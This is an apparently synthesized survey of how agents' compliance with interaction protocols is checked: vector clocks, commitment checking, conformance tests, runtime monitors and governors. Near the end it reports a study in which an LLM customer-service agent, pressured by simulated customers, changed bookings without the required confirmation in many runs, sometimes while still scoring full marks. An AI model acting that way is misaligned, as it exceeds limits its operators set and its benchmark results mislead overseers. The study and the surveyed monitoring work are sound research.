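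The list of agents in an open system changes. Venkatraman and Singh note that a clock can store pairs of an agent's name and its count, so that newcomers can join. The clocks still constrain how strangers build their agents, since every agent has to keep a clock and attach it to every message, but this is a smaller demand than adopting somebody else's programming language.

### Running the check

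An observer orders its messages by timestamp and labels each one with the operation that the protocol attaches to it. It then combines the protocol's commitments into one formula and tests whether it is true at the start of the record. This is a form of model checking, but Venkatraman and Singh build the model from what the agents actually did, because a bidder doesn't have the auctioneer's code.

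The algorithm evaluates the formula from the inside out. To check B1's debt, it first marks the message that delivers the money. It then marks every message that has a marked message somewhere after it. Finally, it checks whether the message that delivers the fish is marked. In the example run it is, because [8,4,2] comes before [8,6,2], so B1 has kept its promise.

This covers promises but not turn-taking. For that, Venkatraman and Singh assume that a proxy, a program between each agent and the rest of the system, keeps the agent to the permitted order of messages. The assumption lets them concentrate on commitments, but it is awkward for an open system, where somebody would have to get strangers to run their agents behind proxies. The method probably doesn't depend on it, because an observer could use the same timestamps to check the order of the messages it sees.

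### Five theorems

CTL is defined over a tree whose branches are alternative futures, but the branches in a message record are events that all happened, in an order that nobody knows exactly. One remedy is to expand the record into every order that the timestamps allow and check them all. This is feasible for six orders, but a single round of announcements and answers has about 655 million if ten bidders all reply.

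Venkatraman and Singh prove five theorems that make the expansion unnecessary and let agents work from partial records:

1. The creditor of a commitment sees both the message that creates it and the message that resolves it.
2. The message that creates a commitment comes before the message that finally settles it, even if the commitment has passed to other agents in between.
3. A check of the compact, partly ordered record gives the same answer as a check of the full expansion.
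4. A check of one agent's own messages gives the same answer as a check of everybody's, provided that the agent sees all the commitments that the rule mentions.
5. The same is true of a group of agents that pool their messages, provided that together they see all those commitments.

The first two follow from the message patterns for the six operations, and the second removes the need for the expansion. B1's Yes, the delivery and the payment all lie on one line of the partial order. B1's debt does not depend on whether B2's messages came earlier or later, so the checker never has to try the possible orderings.

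In the compact record, it has to replace "on every path, sooner or later" with "on some path, sooner or later". All the branches happened, so a payment on any of them counts. This shortcut requires additional messages for delegating and assigning, but their number grows only in proportion to the length of the record.

An observer can also delete messages about settled commitments to keep the record short. But an agent that might have to prove its case to someone else would have a reason to keep those messages.

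In *Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments*, El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues consider the technique effective provided that the system has a small state space. This seems too cautious. Model checking a program often fails because there are too many possible states, but here the states are only the messages in one record. They also object that the 1999 paper gives commitments no formal semantics of their own and treats them as data structures that messages create and remove. This is a fair criticism, but it matters more for reasoning about which commitments follow from which others than for finding out whether B1 has paid.

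### A bidder that does not pay

Suppose B1 takes the fish and sends no money. The auctioneer's record then contains its announcement of 40, B1's Yes and the delivery, but no payment. The algorithm has no payment to mark, so the delivery remains unmarked and the formula is false.

The auctioneer can establish this on its own. It is the creditor, so by the first theorem it would have seen any message that discharged, cancelled or delegated the debt. The commitment also identifies B1 as the debtor, so the auctioneer knows which agent is at fault.

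### An auctioneer that does not deliver

Now suppose B1 says Yes at 40, but the auctioneer sends no fish and announces a price of 45. B1's record suggests that the auctioneer is cheating. But B2 may also have said Yes, in which case the market's rules release the auctioneer from its offer and require it to raise the price. B1 cannot see B2's answer, which went only to the auctioneer. Venkatraman and Singh conclude that a bidder ordinarily cannot decide whether the auctioneer has complied.

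This does not contradict the first theorem, which relies on operations that follow the message patterns. Under those patterns, B1 would see whatever ended the auctioneer's offer, because B1 is its creditor. In this protocol, however, B2's bid can end the offer to B1 without anyone having to tell B1. A designer could require the auctioneer to announce the release, but B1 would then have to take the auctioneer's word that there had been a second bid.

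The timestamps give B1 a clue, though the method doesn't use it. If the announcement of 45 has the timestamp [8,4,2], the auctioneer has heard nothing from B2 since B2's first No, because a second answer would have raised the last number to 4. The auctioneer therefore received no second Yes and can't blame high demand. If the timestamp is [9,4,4], B2 did reply, but B1 can't tell what the reply was.

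B1 can learn more by asking B2 for its record. If that record contains the announcement of 40 and no answer from B2, the two records together show that there was exactly one Yes, so the auctioneer owed B1 the fish. In a traditional fish market, where everyone shouts, any bystander can build the combined record alone. On a network with private messages, the bidders first have to find each other, and they need every bidder's record. With ten bidders, nine records still leave open the possibility that the tenth bidder said Yes, and in an open system that bidder may already have left.

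Pooling message records cannot settle every dispute. The protocol frees the buyer from paying if the fish is spoiled, but if B1 and the auctioneer disagree about whether it is, their records cannot show who is right.

### Falsifying and verifying

The check can verify that B1 complied in a finished auction, but a clean record does not prove that B1's designer built it correctly. Venkatraman and Singh write that the method can "only falsify (but not verify)" the correctness of an agent's design.

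Suppose B1's designer programmed it to default on any purchase above 1,000. In a market where fish costs 40, B1 will have a perfect record for as long as it trades there.

A long clean record is still evidence. If B1 has paid in all 1,000 of its auctions, a statistician would usually infer, with 95% confidence, that it defaults in fewer than about 0.3% of such auctions. But this assumes that future auctions will resemble past ones, and an agent that chooses when to default can do so in an auction unlike those in its record.

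A failed check can show that B1 broke its promise, but not why. Singh gives the example of a trustworthy friend who promises him a lift to the airport and then fails to appear, perhaps because of an emergency. The friend has still violated the commitment. Whether to forgive the friend is a separate question, which Singh argues people can discuss sensibly only once they agree on what happened.

### Honest timestamps and reliable delivery

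Venkatraman and Singh assume that agents do not forge their timestamps. In the example run, the auctioneer's clock stands at [7,4,2] after it receives B1's Yes, so every later message it sends should have at least a 4 in second place. An auctioneer that regretted its price could send a cancellation with the forged timestamp [8,2,2]. B1 would then conclude that the auctioneer had withdrawn the offer before receiving the Yes. The paper leaves the problem of agents that fake messages or deny receiving them to later work. Catching such agents takes signatures or records that nobody can secretly alter.

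The method also assumes that every message arrives, although the vector clocks can handle messages that arrive out of order. If the network loses B1's payment message, the auctioneer's record will show a default and B1's will show a payment, even though both agents have been honest.

### Promises to pay "eventually"

Like the law firm's debt for the book, B1's promise to pay has no deadline. B1 could still pay after any finite record ends, so no such record can show that B1 has broken the promise.

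Computer scientists call such a requirement a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, presents the opposite difficulty. A single resale breaks a promise never to resell the fish, but no finite record can show that the buyer has kept the promise for good.

The 1999 method avoids the difficulty by checking only finished runs. Venkatraman and Singh's models of the auctioneer and B1 each finish in an "end" state, so a payment that is missing by then will never come. Singh later used the same idea to define compliance, saying that an agent complies if no run ends while the agent still owes something that is due.

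This works for a fish market that closes at noon. Two agents on the internet may have no closing time, and the one that owes money has an interest in saying the interaction is still going on. Venkatraman and Singh write that if a bidder backs down from a successful bid, the auctioneer can establish immediately that it is cheating, which is right if the bidder sends a cancellation. If the bidder goes quiet instead, the auctioneer has to wait until the run ends.

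Vector clocks cannot supply the natural solution, a deadline, because they count events and do not measure elapsed time. The timestamps show that the payment at [8,6,2] came after the fish at [8,4,2], but not how long after.

### Adding time limits

Mallya, Yolum and Singh, in *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents*, added calendar time to commitments. In their notation a debtor can promise that something will happen at some moment between two dates, or that something will remain true throughout the period between them. They then worked out the earliest moment at which anyone could know that the debtor had kept or broken each kind of promise. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, distinguish the same cases:

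| Promise | When a record can show it kept | When a record can show it broken |
|---|---|---|
| to do something eventually | when the debtor does it | never |
| to do something between t₁ and t₂ | when the debtor does it in that period | when t₂ passes and the debtor has not done it |
| to keep something true from t₁ to t₂ | when t₂ passes and it has stayed true | as soon as it is false in that period |

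If the fish market required payment within an hour of delivery, the auctioneer could establish a default once that hour had passed, without arguing about whether the auction had ended.

Mallya and colleagues also gave every commitment its own identifier. Someone who promises twice to pay $5 owes two payments, and without identifiers a checker might accept one payment for both.

Time limits can make a promise impossible to keep. Mallya and colleagues describe a hotel coupon that expires today but applies only to a stay during the spring break, months away. Nobody can know whether the hotel has honoured the offer until then, when the coupon will have expired, so the hotel can never fulfil the promise. In another example, a rental company guarantees on a Friday that a car will run for two days and promises a replacement if it doesn't, but closes for the weekend. If the car breaks down on Saturday,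 it is already too late to get a replacement. Mallya and colleagues regard a promise that nobody can ever resolve as no better than a broken one, and their method can identify some of these promises in advance.

Checking deadlines also requires a way to track time. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring Time-Aware Social Commitments with Reactive Event Calculus*, built a monitor, a program that compares a message record with a protocol and reports violations. The monitor updates its state only when an event arrives, so it can miss violations that consist of nothing happening, such as a debtor's failure to pay. They therefore send it regular "tick" events with the current time, and a "complete" event when the run is over.

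The monitor was tested on a car rental. The agency guarantees that the car will not break down in the first three days, and promises to replace it within a day if it does. In the test record, the car breaks down during the guarantee period and the agency takes four days to replace it. The monitor reports that the agency broke its promise to replace the car, and that the customer kept both of his promises to return the cars. It processed the whole record in 2.85 seconds on a laptop.

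The monitor works from a single sequence of events, and Chesani and colleagues assume in their 2012 paper that no two events happen at the same instant. Venkatraman and Singh had used vector clocks so that agents would not need a single sequence. If B1 and the auctioneer each run a monitor, they may disagree about whether a payment made one second before noon arrived in time. This hardly matters for a rental period of several days, but it could matter for agents that trade many times a second. Mallya and colleagues left combining their time limits with the vector-clock scheme to future research.

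### Limited use in practice

Unverifiability may not have been the main thing holding agent languages back, because commitments gave them the checkable meanings that FIPA's definitions lacked and still had not spread by 2012. Chesani and colleagues wrote that year that commitments were "yet to be seen at work in concrete applications". They blamed the lack of deadlines, the lack of good monitoring tools, and notations too simple for real contracts. Most notations could not express a promise to pay an amount calculated later, such as a rental fee that depends on the type of car and the number of days.

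This is some evidence that a protocol can fail to succeed even when compliance can be checked. The evidence isn't strong, because researchers mostly offered commitments as a way to specify protocols, not as a finished standard that companies could install.

*AgentLTL* (2026) applies temporal logic to language-model agents that call software tools, with rules about which calls an agent must make and in what order. In one example, an agent gives identical answers to the same question about some code in two runs, but in one run it never retrieves any of the code. A test of the answer passes both runs, while a rule requiring retrieval before the answer would fail the run that skipped it.

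The rules in *AgentLTL* build on a logic for finite records, in which "eventually" means before the record ends, so a step still missing when the run ends counts as a violation. Developers checking their own agents this way can log every tool call and decide when a run has ended. B1 could do neither when it tried to find out whether the auctioneer had cheated.

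## Checks made before agents interact

In the fish market, B1 could not tell whether the auctioneer had cheated, because B2's answer went only to the auctioneer. This problem was predictable from the auction's rules before the first bid. Other failures can also be predicted, such as when a customer's agent cannot handle the reply "out of stock". Researchers have therefore developed checks that need no message record. Some compare an agent's policy with the protocol it is supposed to follow, and others examine the protocol alone.

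### Comparing a policy with a protocol

In *Verification of Protocol Conformance and Agent Interoperability* (2006), Baldoni, Baroglio, Martelli and Patti treat both the protocol and the agent's policy as finite automata. A finite automaton is a fixed set of states with arrows between them. Here each arrow stands for a message and leads to the state that the conversation is in afterwards. Five states are enough for a simple purchase in which the customer accepts an offer by paying:

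| State | Who sends next | Permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | customer | request (go to 2) |
| 2. Requested | merchant | offer (go to 3) or unavailable (go to 5) |
| 3. Offered | customer | pay (go to 4) or reject (go to 5) |
| 4. Paid | merchant | deliver (go to 5) or refund (go to 5) |
| 5. End | nobody | none |

The policy of the law firm's agent is the same kind of automaton. It shows, at each point, which messages the agent might send and which it can handle.

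The obvious test, checking that the protocol permits every conversation the policy can produce, can pass an agent that cannot handle every reply the protocol allows. Suppose the firm's programmers forgot that a book might be out of stock, so that after a request their agent can handle only an offer. The agent passes because all the conversations it can complete are legal. But if the bookseller replies "unavailable", the agent does not recognise the reply and keeps waiting for an offer.

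Baldoni, Baroglio, Martelli and Patti avoid this by setting different requirements for sending and receiving. At each point in the conversation, the agent may send only messages that the protocol permits, but it need not be able to send them all. It must be able to receive every message that the protocol permits the other party to send.

A bookseller that never sends "refund", because it offers only books on its shelves, therefore conforms. The law firm's agent fails if it cannot handle "unavailable". It also fails if it answers the $12 offer with a counteroffer, because the protocol has no such message and the bookseller's agent may not be able to handle it. A bookseller whose agent can handle counteroffers still conforms, since no conforming customer will send one.

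An agent's policy can leave out some of the messages the agent is permitted to send, but it must include at least one wherever it is the agent's turn. A bookseller that never answered requests, for example, would leave every customer waiting.

A program can run the test by stepping through the two automata together from their starting states, following shared messages and comparing what each automaton allows. Two automata with five states each have only 25 pairs of states, so the test is quick and always ends.

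Two agents that pass separately can complete a purchase together, even though neither developer has seen the other's policy. Suppose both agents are in the same state of the protocol and it is the bookseller's turn. Because both passed the test, the bookseller's agent sends only a message the protocol permits, and the law firm's agent can receive it. Both then move to the same next state, where the same reasoning applies. This protocol has no loops, so the conversation ends after at most four messages. With 500 customers and 500 merchants there are 250,000 possible pairs, but 1,000 tests against the protocol, one per agent, cover them all.

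The automata contain message types but not amounts, so a customer that sends "pay" with $1 conforms as well as one that pays $12. The result also depends on each state having only one sender. If the merchant could withdraw its offer in state 3, the withdrawal and the payment might cross, and the two agents would end up in different states.

Chopra (2008), in *Commitment Alignment*, would instead judge a customer by whether it keeps its commitments, so a customer that pays without first accepting the offer has done nothing wrong, even if the protocol requires acceptance first. That seems right for deciding whom to blame. But a merchant's software may have no code to handle a payment that arrives before an acceptance, and the automaton test can warn a developer about that.

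### Whether participants can judge each other

Even if every agent conforms to a protocol, the protocol may not be transparent, so participants may be unable to tell whether others have kept their promises to them. *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) shows how combining protocols can remove transparency and how designers can restore it.

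In one example, a shopkeeper has promised to hand over goods if a client pays. Both can see the payment and the handover, so each can tell when the promise falls due and when the shopkeeper has kept it.

The shop then starts delivering to people's homes by courier. Baldoni and colleagues build this arrangement from smaller protocols. In one, the shopkeeper offers to have the goods delivered if the client pays, and in another, the courier delivers them to the client. The participants in each protocol see everything that happens in it. Once the protocols are combined, however, the shopkeeper does not see the delivery that fulfils his promise, so he does not know whether he still owes the client anything.

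The client can still judge the shopkeeper. The problem is more serious if the client pays after delivery, because a shopkeeper who has received no money cannot tell whether the client is refusing to pay or is still waiting for the parcel.

Baldoni and colleagues prove that combining two protocols can leave participants unable to check each other's compliance, even if each protocol was verifiable on its own. Their proof uses a promise that depends on an event outside its own protocol. For example, the law firm might promise to pay the bookseller once the book is in a parcel locker. A separate protocol has a courier put parcels in the locker and report to the courier company's dispatcher. In the first protocol nothing reaches the locker, so the payment never falls due and there is nothing to check. In the second, the dispatcher gets all the information it needs. When the two are combined, the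 payment can fall due without the firm or the bookseller finding out. A designer who assembles a protocol from verified parts therefore also has to check the combined protocol.

When some participants cannot see an event, one who can see it can report it to them. The courier sends the shopkeeper a message that commits the courier to the truth of the claim that the goods have arrived. Baldoni and colleagues call this a dialectical commitment, as opposed to a practical commitment to do something. The participants agree in advance to treat such a claim as if they had seen the event themselves. For each event that matters to a promise, an algorithm can automatically find a participant who can see the event and add a message from that participant to everyone who cannot. This works only if at least one participant sees each such event.

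The remedy covers the client who pays after delivery, but the paper's formal definition of a verifiable protocol does not rule out that case, because it requires the creditor to accept that a promise has been kept but not to know when it has fallen due.

With the added message, the shopkeeper accepts that the delivery took place but still does not know that it did. A courier that leaves the parcel with the wrong neighbour may report a delivery in good faith. If the client says that nothing came, the shopkeeper has two conflicting reports, and the protocol ensures only that the courier is answerable for its own report.

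### Agreeing on which commitments exist

Two agents can judge whether one of them has kept a promise only if they agree that the promise was made. *Constitutive Interoperability* (Chopra and Singh, 2008) defines two agents as interoperable if, whenever one concludes from its messages that the other owes it something, the other concludes the same. The reverse is not required, because no harm is done if the bookseller believes it owes the law firm a receipt that the firm does not expect. Chopra and Singh compare the agents' conclusions only when no messages are in transit, since a payment on its way would otherwise look like a disagreement.

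In one scheme, each agent declares what it takes each message to mean, and a procedure compares the two declarations. Suppose both agents take "offer" to mean that the merchant will send the goods if the customer pays, but the customer counts cash as payment and the merchant accepts only credit cards. The procedure rejects the pair because a customer who paid cash would think the goods were due, and the merchant would disagree.

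In another example, a merchant sells only to adults. If the merchant treats a credit card as proof of age and the customer expects to send a date of birth as well, the pair passes the check, because the customer will do more than the merchant needs. The pair fails if the merchant also wants a date of birth but the customer thinks the card is enough. The procedure compares one pair of agents at a time, so a bookseller would have to repeat it for each new customer unless they had all adopted the meanings in a shared protocol.

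Even agents that agree on every meaning can reach different conclusions if their messages cross. In an example of Chopra's, a bookseller called Bookie offers Alice a book for $12, and Alice pays at about the moment that Bookie cancels the offer:

| | Alice | Bookie |
|---|---|---|
| First | receives the offer | sends the offer |
| Second | sends $12 | sends the cancellation |
| Third | receives the cancellation | receives $12 |
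| Conclusion | the cancellation came too late, so Bookie owes her the book | the payment came too late, so he owes her nothing |

Both have been honest, and waiting will not help them, since every message has already arrived.

A repeated offer can cause similar trouble. Suppose Bookie hears nothing from Alice and sends his offer again while her rejection of the first one is on its way. Bookie sees two offers followed by a rejection, and concludes that the offer has been rejected. Alice sees an offer, her own rejection and then another offer, which is what she would see if Bookie had read her rejection and decided to try again. The vector clocks from the fish market would let Alice tell these two cases apart. They would also show that the payment and the cancellation had crossed, but not which should count.

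Chopra has the protocol specify whether payment or cancellation takes priority. If payment does, Bookie has to confirm, when the $12 arrives, that he owes Alice the book. If cancellation does, Alice has to release him from the debt, and a real protocol would also need a rule for returning her money. A second copy of an offer has no effect, so to try again after a rejection, Bookie has to give the new offer a new identifier. Chopra proves that under such rules, crossing messages cannot cause a lasting disagreement about who owes what. The proof assumes that the agents give messages the same meanings, and that the network loses no messages and delivers those from one agent to another in the order they were sent.

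The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a current protocol developed under Google's lead to let AI agents shop for their users, has a similar weakness. In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) restated its checkout process in a formal protocol language and noticed that UCP implicitly assumes the shopper's agent waits for each response before sending anything else. If the agent changes an order and then completes the purchase without waiting, the merchant may process the completion first and sell the shopper the wrong items. The researchers present this as a possible failure, not one that has cost a shopper money. They found it by studying the specification, without needing a dispute between agents to reveal it.

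### Policies that outsiders cannot inspect

The automaton test needs only the law firm's own policy and the public protocol, so the firm can run it in private. This suits secretive vendors, but the bookseller has to take the firm's word for the result.

Even an honest statement covers only the version that the firm tested. If the firm later changes a setting, the running policy may differ from the declared one. Declarations of what messages mean have the same weakness. Chopra and Singh describe them as giving the meanings that an agent "(presumably) respects", and treat checking actual behaviour as a different problem. A published policy is still of some use to the bookseller, because a message that the policy rules out would show that the declaration was wrong.

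An agent that runs on a large language model may have no policy to declare. Its next message depends on its instructions, the whole conversation so far and often chance, so its behaviour cannot be drawn as an automaton small enough to check step by step. Wooldridge's verification problem arises again here, because even the agent's owner cannot read the program. The developer can write the protocol's rules into the model's instructions, but then has to find out how well the model follows them.

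Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested a simulated airline's customer-service agent, which had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. With cooperative customers, an ordinary agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 kept to the rule in all 50 tasks. Sikaroudi then had the simulated customers respond to the agent's first request by telling it to stop asking and just do it, though they would say yes if it asked again. With these customers, the agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent using the older gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

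A developer who had tested the Haiku agent only with polite customers could reasonably have declared that it conformed. The benchmark's scores would not have revealed the mistake. In the first set of runs under pressure, the agent broke the rule in 13 tasks but still got full marks in 8 of them because the final booking was correct.

### Letting the model choose only among permitted messages

If nobody can establish in advance which messages a model will send, its developer can restrict its options. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 do this with an adapter, code that sits between the model and the network. The adapter uses the protocol to work out which messages are legal at that moment, and the model chooses one and fills in the details.

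*Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) uses protocols written in BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, and an adapter from the programming model *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023). A BSPL protocol specifies what an agent must know before it can send each message and what new information the message creates, rather than an explicit message order. In Ahoy's purchase protocol, the seller cannot quote a price before it receives a request, because the quote has to repeat the request's identifier. The seller cannot tell the shipper to send the goods before the buyer accepts, because the acceptance contains the address. The buyer cannot both accept and reject, because each creates a value for the same field, which can have only one value per purchase.

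Joshi and colleagues gave an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 a goal in plain English. The agent asked for quotes for a pen, received offers of $5 and $4, and accepted the cheaper one, using four calls to the model. With no new code, it also played a merchant in a packing and delivery protocol, and then played both roles at once over 20 messages. The adapter never had to reject a message the model proposed. This is encouraging, but they tried only a handful of scenarios, with one model and no other agent for comparison.

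A permitted message can still be false. In Ahoy's purchase protocol, as in the courier example, the shipper sends the delivery message to the buyer, and the seller does not see it. The seller learns that the purchase is over when the buyer sends "completed". But the buyer needs only the identifier, the item and the price to send "completed", and it has all three as soon as it receives the quote. The adapter would therefore let the model send "completed" before anyone had shipped the goods.

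Sikaroudi's library, Concordat, applies the same approach to the airline agent. The protocol has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and the tools that change bookings are available to the model only in the second. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the agent to "confirmed". Under pressure from customers, this agent made no unconfirmed changes in any run. It passed 105 of 128 runs with Haiku, against 112 for the ordinary agent, and 22 of 50 with gpt-4.1, against 20. Neither difference is statistically significant. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the ordinary agent passed, the ordinary agent broke the rule to pass, while the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human.

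As Sikaroudi acknowledges, the count of zero violations was guaranteed, because the same search for a "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. A customer who said "yes, but not that one" would also have unlocked them. The more informative results are how often the ordinary agent broke the rule and how little the restriction hindered the agent.

Concordat also brings back a form of conformance test, which is possible because its protocols are finite automata, even though the model is not one. When a developer defines an agent, the library checks that every state can lead to an ending. If someone later extends a refund agent with an "instant refund" that skips the identity check and human approval, the library rejects the new version before it runs.

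Other projects generate more of the code. In *Interaction Protocols in an Imperative Agent-Oriented Programming Language*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2025) give rules for automatically producing adapters from BSPL protocols for agents written in the SARL language. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) generate a program for every agent from one description of the whole workflow.

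In one of Bollig and colleagues' workflows, a planner sends a plan to an executor and sometimes also to a reviewer, and an orchestrator combines what comes back. If the orchestrator took messages as they arrived, it might process the executor's result before the reviewer's critique and get stuck. In the generated code, the planner signals to the orchestrator whether there will be a review, so the orchestrator waits for the right messages. Bollig and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that the generated programs cannot deadlock, whichever branches the models choose. The proof does not cover the quality of the plan or the review.

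That guarantee requires every participant to run its generated program, which is reasonable when one company owns all the agents but demanding when they belong to strangers. An adapter, by contrast, can be adopted by one party alone. Christie and colleagues built a shopping agent on the adapter that Chopra, Christie and Singh describe in *Peach* (2026), and used a translating program to connect it to a sample merchant from Google's UCP project. The merchant's software did not have to adopt the formal protocol.

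But an adapter constrains only the agent behind it. If the law firm installs one, it can be confident that its own model will not send a message out of turn. The bookseller cannot see whether the firm has installed an adapter. Even if the firm has, the bookseller has no assurance that it will be paid the $12, because the adapter can block forbidden messages but the model can still take delivery of the book and then send nothing.

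## Third parties that watch or filter every message

An observer that heard every message in the fish market could have settled B1's dispute with the auctioneer, because it would have known how B2 answered. Researchers have built two kinds of system around such an observer. In one, a monitor checks the agents' messages and reports violations but does not prevent them. In the other, called regimentation, an intermediary receives each message first and forwards it only if the protocol permits it, which makes violations impossible.

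### Events and expectations

SOCS-SI is a monitor that Italian researchers built in the early 2000s as part of a European project. It can take its messages from a user's keyboard, a log file or a tool that watches the network, as Alberti, Chesani and colleagues (2004), in *A demonstration of SOCS-SI*, explain. From the messages so far, it works out what else ought to happen. Alberti calls these predictions expectations, because nobody can force an autonomous agent to fulfil them. The notation has three basic terms:

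| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H(e, t) | event e happened at time t |
| E(e, t) | event e should happen at time t |
| EN(e, t) | event e should not happen at time t |

A protocol is a set of rules with events on the left and expectations on the right. One of Alberti's rules makes a buyer's payment follow the seller's delivery. In a simplified form, and with a deadline of 24 hours added, it becomes:

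H(deliver(S, B, item, price), t₁) → E(pay(B, S, item, price), t₂) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ≤ t₁ + 24

Here S is the seller and B the buyer. When a delivery matches the left side, the monitor fills in the names, the item and the price, and then waits for a payment that matches the right side. Suppose the bookseller delivers the $12 book to the law firm at hour 10:

| Hour | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | H(deliver(bookseller, firm, book, 12), 10) | H(deliver(bookseller, firm, book, 12), 10) |
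| 30 | H(pay(firm, bookseller, book, 12), 30) | no event |
| 34 | no event | no event |
| Result | fulfilled at hour 30 | violated once hour 34 has passed |

If the firm sends $10 at hour 30, the payment does not match, because the price must be the same on both sides of the rule. The expectation stays open, and the monitor reports a violation after hour 34. A test that checked only message types would accept the $10. If the rule had no deadline, SOCS-SI could report the missing payment only after someone declared the record complete.

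Rules can also forbid events or require earlier ones. In an auction, a rule with EN on the right can forbid the auctioneer from telling a bidder that it lost after telling it that it won. Another rule requires the auctioneer to have opened the auction before any bid, so an agent that bids in an unopened auction immediately causes a violation.

### The work of proving a violation

SOCS-SI only needs to find one set of expectations that fits both the rules and the events to show that a record complies, but it has to rule out every alternative before it can report a violation. Alberti measured the effect of this difference in an auction with four messages per bidder: an invitation, a bid, a closing notice and a result. In the runs with a violation, one bidder never got its result.

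The first version of the test had a rule with two branches, "expect a win message" or "expect a lose message". Whenever an event fulfilled an expectation, the program also kept open the possibility that a different event fulfilled it. It took 7 seconds to find the violation with three bidders and 55 seconds with four. With five, Alberti stopped it after several minutes. In the second version, the rule expected a single result whose value could be "win" or "lose", and the program settled on the first event that matched. This version found the violation among 50 bidders in 26 seconds, on a PC with a 2 GHz processor.

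On records without a violation, the first version was faster, taking 21 seconds with 50 bidders while the second took 30. A designer who tested the monitor only on well-behaved agents would therefore have chosen the version that fails when an agent cheats. Even the second version handled only about eight messages a second, which is enough for a small auction but not for agents that trade quickly.

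### Messages that the monitor does not see

SOCS-SI treats a missing payment as a broken promise. This is sound if the monitor records every message, but a monitor on the internet often misses some. Researchers call this problem partial observability. *Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2022) considers two causes, computers that have no recorder and recorders that stop too early. If the recorder on the law firm's side stopped at hour 20, the lack of a recorded payment at hour 30 is not evidence of default.

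Trace expressions are a notation for protocols that researchers in Genoa designed for monitors. An expression describes all the conversations still possible. Each time a message arrives, the monitor replaces the expression with one describing what may follow that message. If the expression doesn't allow the message, the message is a violation. In this notation, a : b means a and then b, a ∨ b means one or the other, and a | b means both, interleaved in any order. Expressions can also refer to themselves, so they can describe protocols that no finite automaton can, such as one in which an agent must close every order it has opened, however many there are. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) cites experiments in which checking time was in most cases proportional to the length of the record.

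Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues, in *Agent Interaction Protocols*, consider a book order that passes through several people, some of whom use WhatsApp and some email:

| Step | Message | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice asks her mother, Barbara, to buy a book | WhatsApp |
| 2 | Barbara asks Carol, at the shop, to reserve it | email |
| 3 | Carol asks Dave, in the warehouse, whether it is in stock | WhatsApp |
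| 4, if in stock | Dave tells Emily to take it to the shop | WhatsApp |
| 5, if in stock | Emily tells Barbara that it is there | email |
| 4, if not | Dave orders it from Frank, at the publisher | email |
| 5, if not | Frank tells Barbara that it will take two days | WhatsApp |

Suppose the monitor can see WhatsApp messages but not emails. If it kept the full protocol, it would wait for Barbara's email to Carol, see Carol's message to Dave instead, and wrongly report a violation. Ancona and colleagues therefore remove the invisible messages from the protocol, which leaves:

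(Alice to Barbara) : (Carol to Dave) : ((Dave to Emily) ∨ (Frank to Barbara))

The monitor can still detect a violation if Carol contacts Dave before Alice has asked for anything, or if Frank promises the book in two days when Dave has already sent Emily to fetch it. But it can't detect that Barbara forgot to write and Carol checked the stock on her own initiative, because the visible messages are the same as in a proper order.

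Some channels are unreliable, so the monitor misses some of the messages sent on them. In one version of the example, it observes 95% of Frank's messages. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (2024) says that work on trace expressions deals with this by removing the affected events or making them optional. If Frank's message is optional, the monitor no longer reports a violation when it merely missed the message, but it also can't detect when he fails to send one.

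Dividing the work among several monitors makes these gaps more serious. If one monitor watches Alice and Barbara and another watches Carol and Dave, neither can check whether Alice's message came before Carol's. A monitor that watches both Alice and Carol can, whether or not it also watches the others. A designer who knows the protocol can therefore sometimes divide the agents among monitors without losing any checks.

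### Estimating what a lost message was

A monitor that knows it has missed something can estimate what it was. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, attach probabilities to the messages that are possible at each point. Their example is a Mars rover that receives a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While it drives itself, the probabilities are:

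| Message | Probability | Rover's mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ping | 0.90 | driving itself |
| maximum speed | 0.05 | maximum speed |
| stop | 0.03 | stopped |
| low speed | 0.02 | low speed |

If a message fails to arrive, there is a 90% chance that the rover should carry on driving itself. If two in a row are missing, the probability that both were pings is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The probability that the rover should be driving itself is slightly higher, because the first lost message might have changed its speed and the second might have returned control. Ancona and colleagues define the probability of the current state separately from the probability of the exact messages. A later message can correct the estimate. "Keep" is possible only when Earth has taken control, so if it arrives after a gap, the lost message was not a ping.

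The rover may also ask other rovers nearby what they received at that moment. If they all received something other than a general order to obey, it can rule that order out.

This approach suits a rover deciding what to do next better than a bookseller deciding whether to accuse a customer. A 90% probability that the customer paid does not settle a dispute over $12. The rover can also detect a missing message because one is due every half hour, whereas a purchase has no such timetable. Mission control can supply realistic probabilities for its own messages, but nobody has them for a stranger's agent, which may have been written to default only when the stakes are high.

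### Governors in electronic institutions

An electronic institution is an online market or other meeting place whose software enforces its rules. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that can run any institution from a written specification. The specification divides the institution into scenes, such as a room where traders find partners and a room where they hold an auction, and gives each scene its own protocol. Every agent that enters gets a governor, a program that belongs to the institution, and can communicate with the other agents only through it.

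A bid takes the following route:

1. The bidder sends the bid to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager.
2. The scene manager checks whether the protocol allows this message at this point, and whether the content satisfies any constraints.
3. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates its record of the scene and sends the bid to the recipients' governors, which deliver it.
4. If the bid is not valid, the bidder's governor tells the bidder that it failed.

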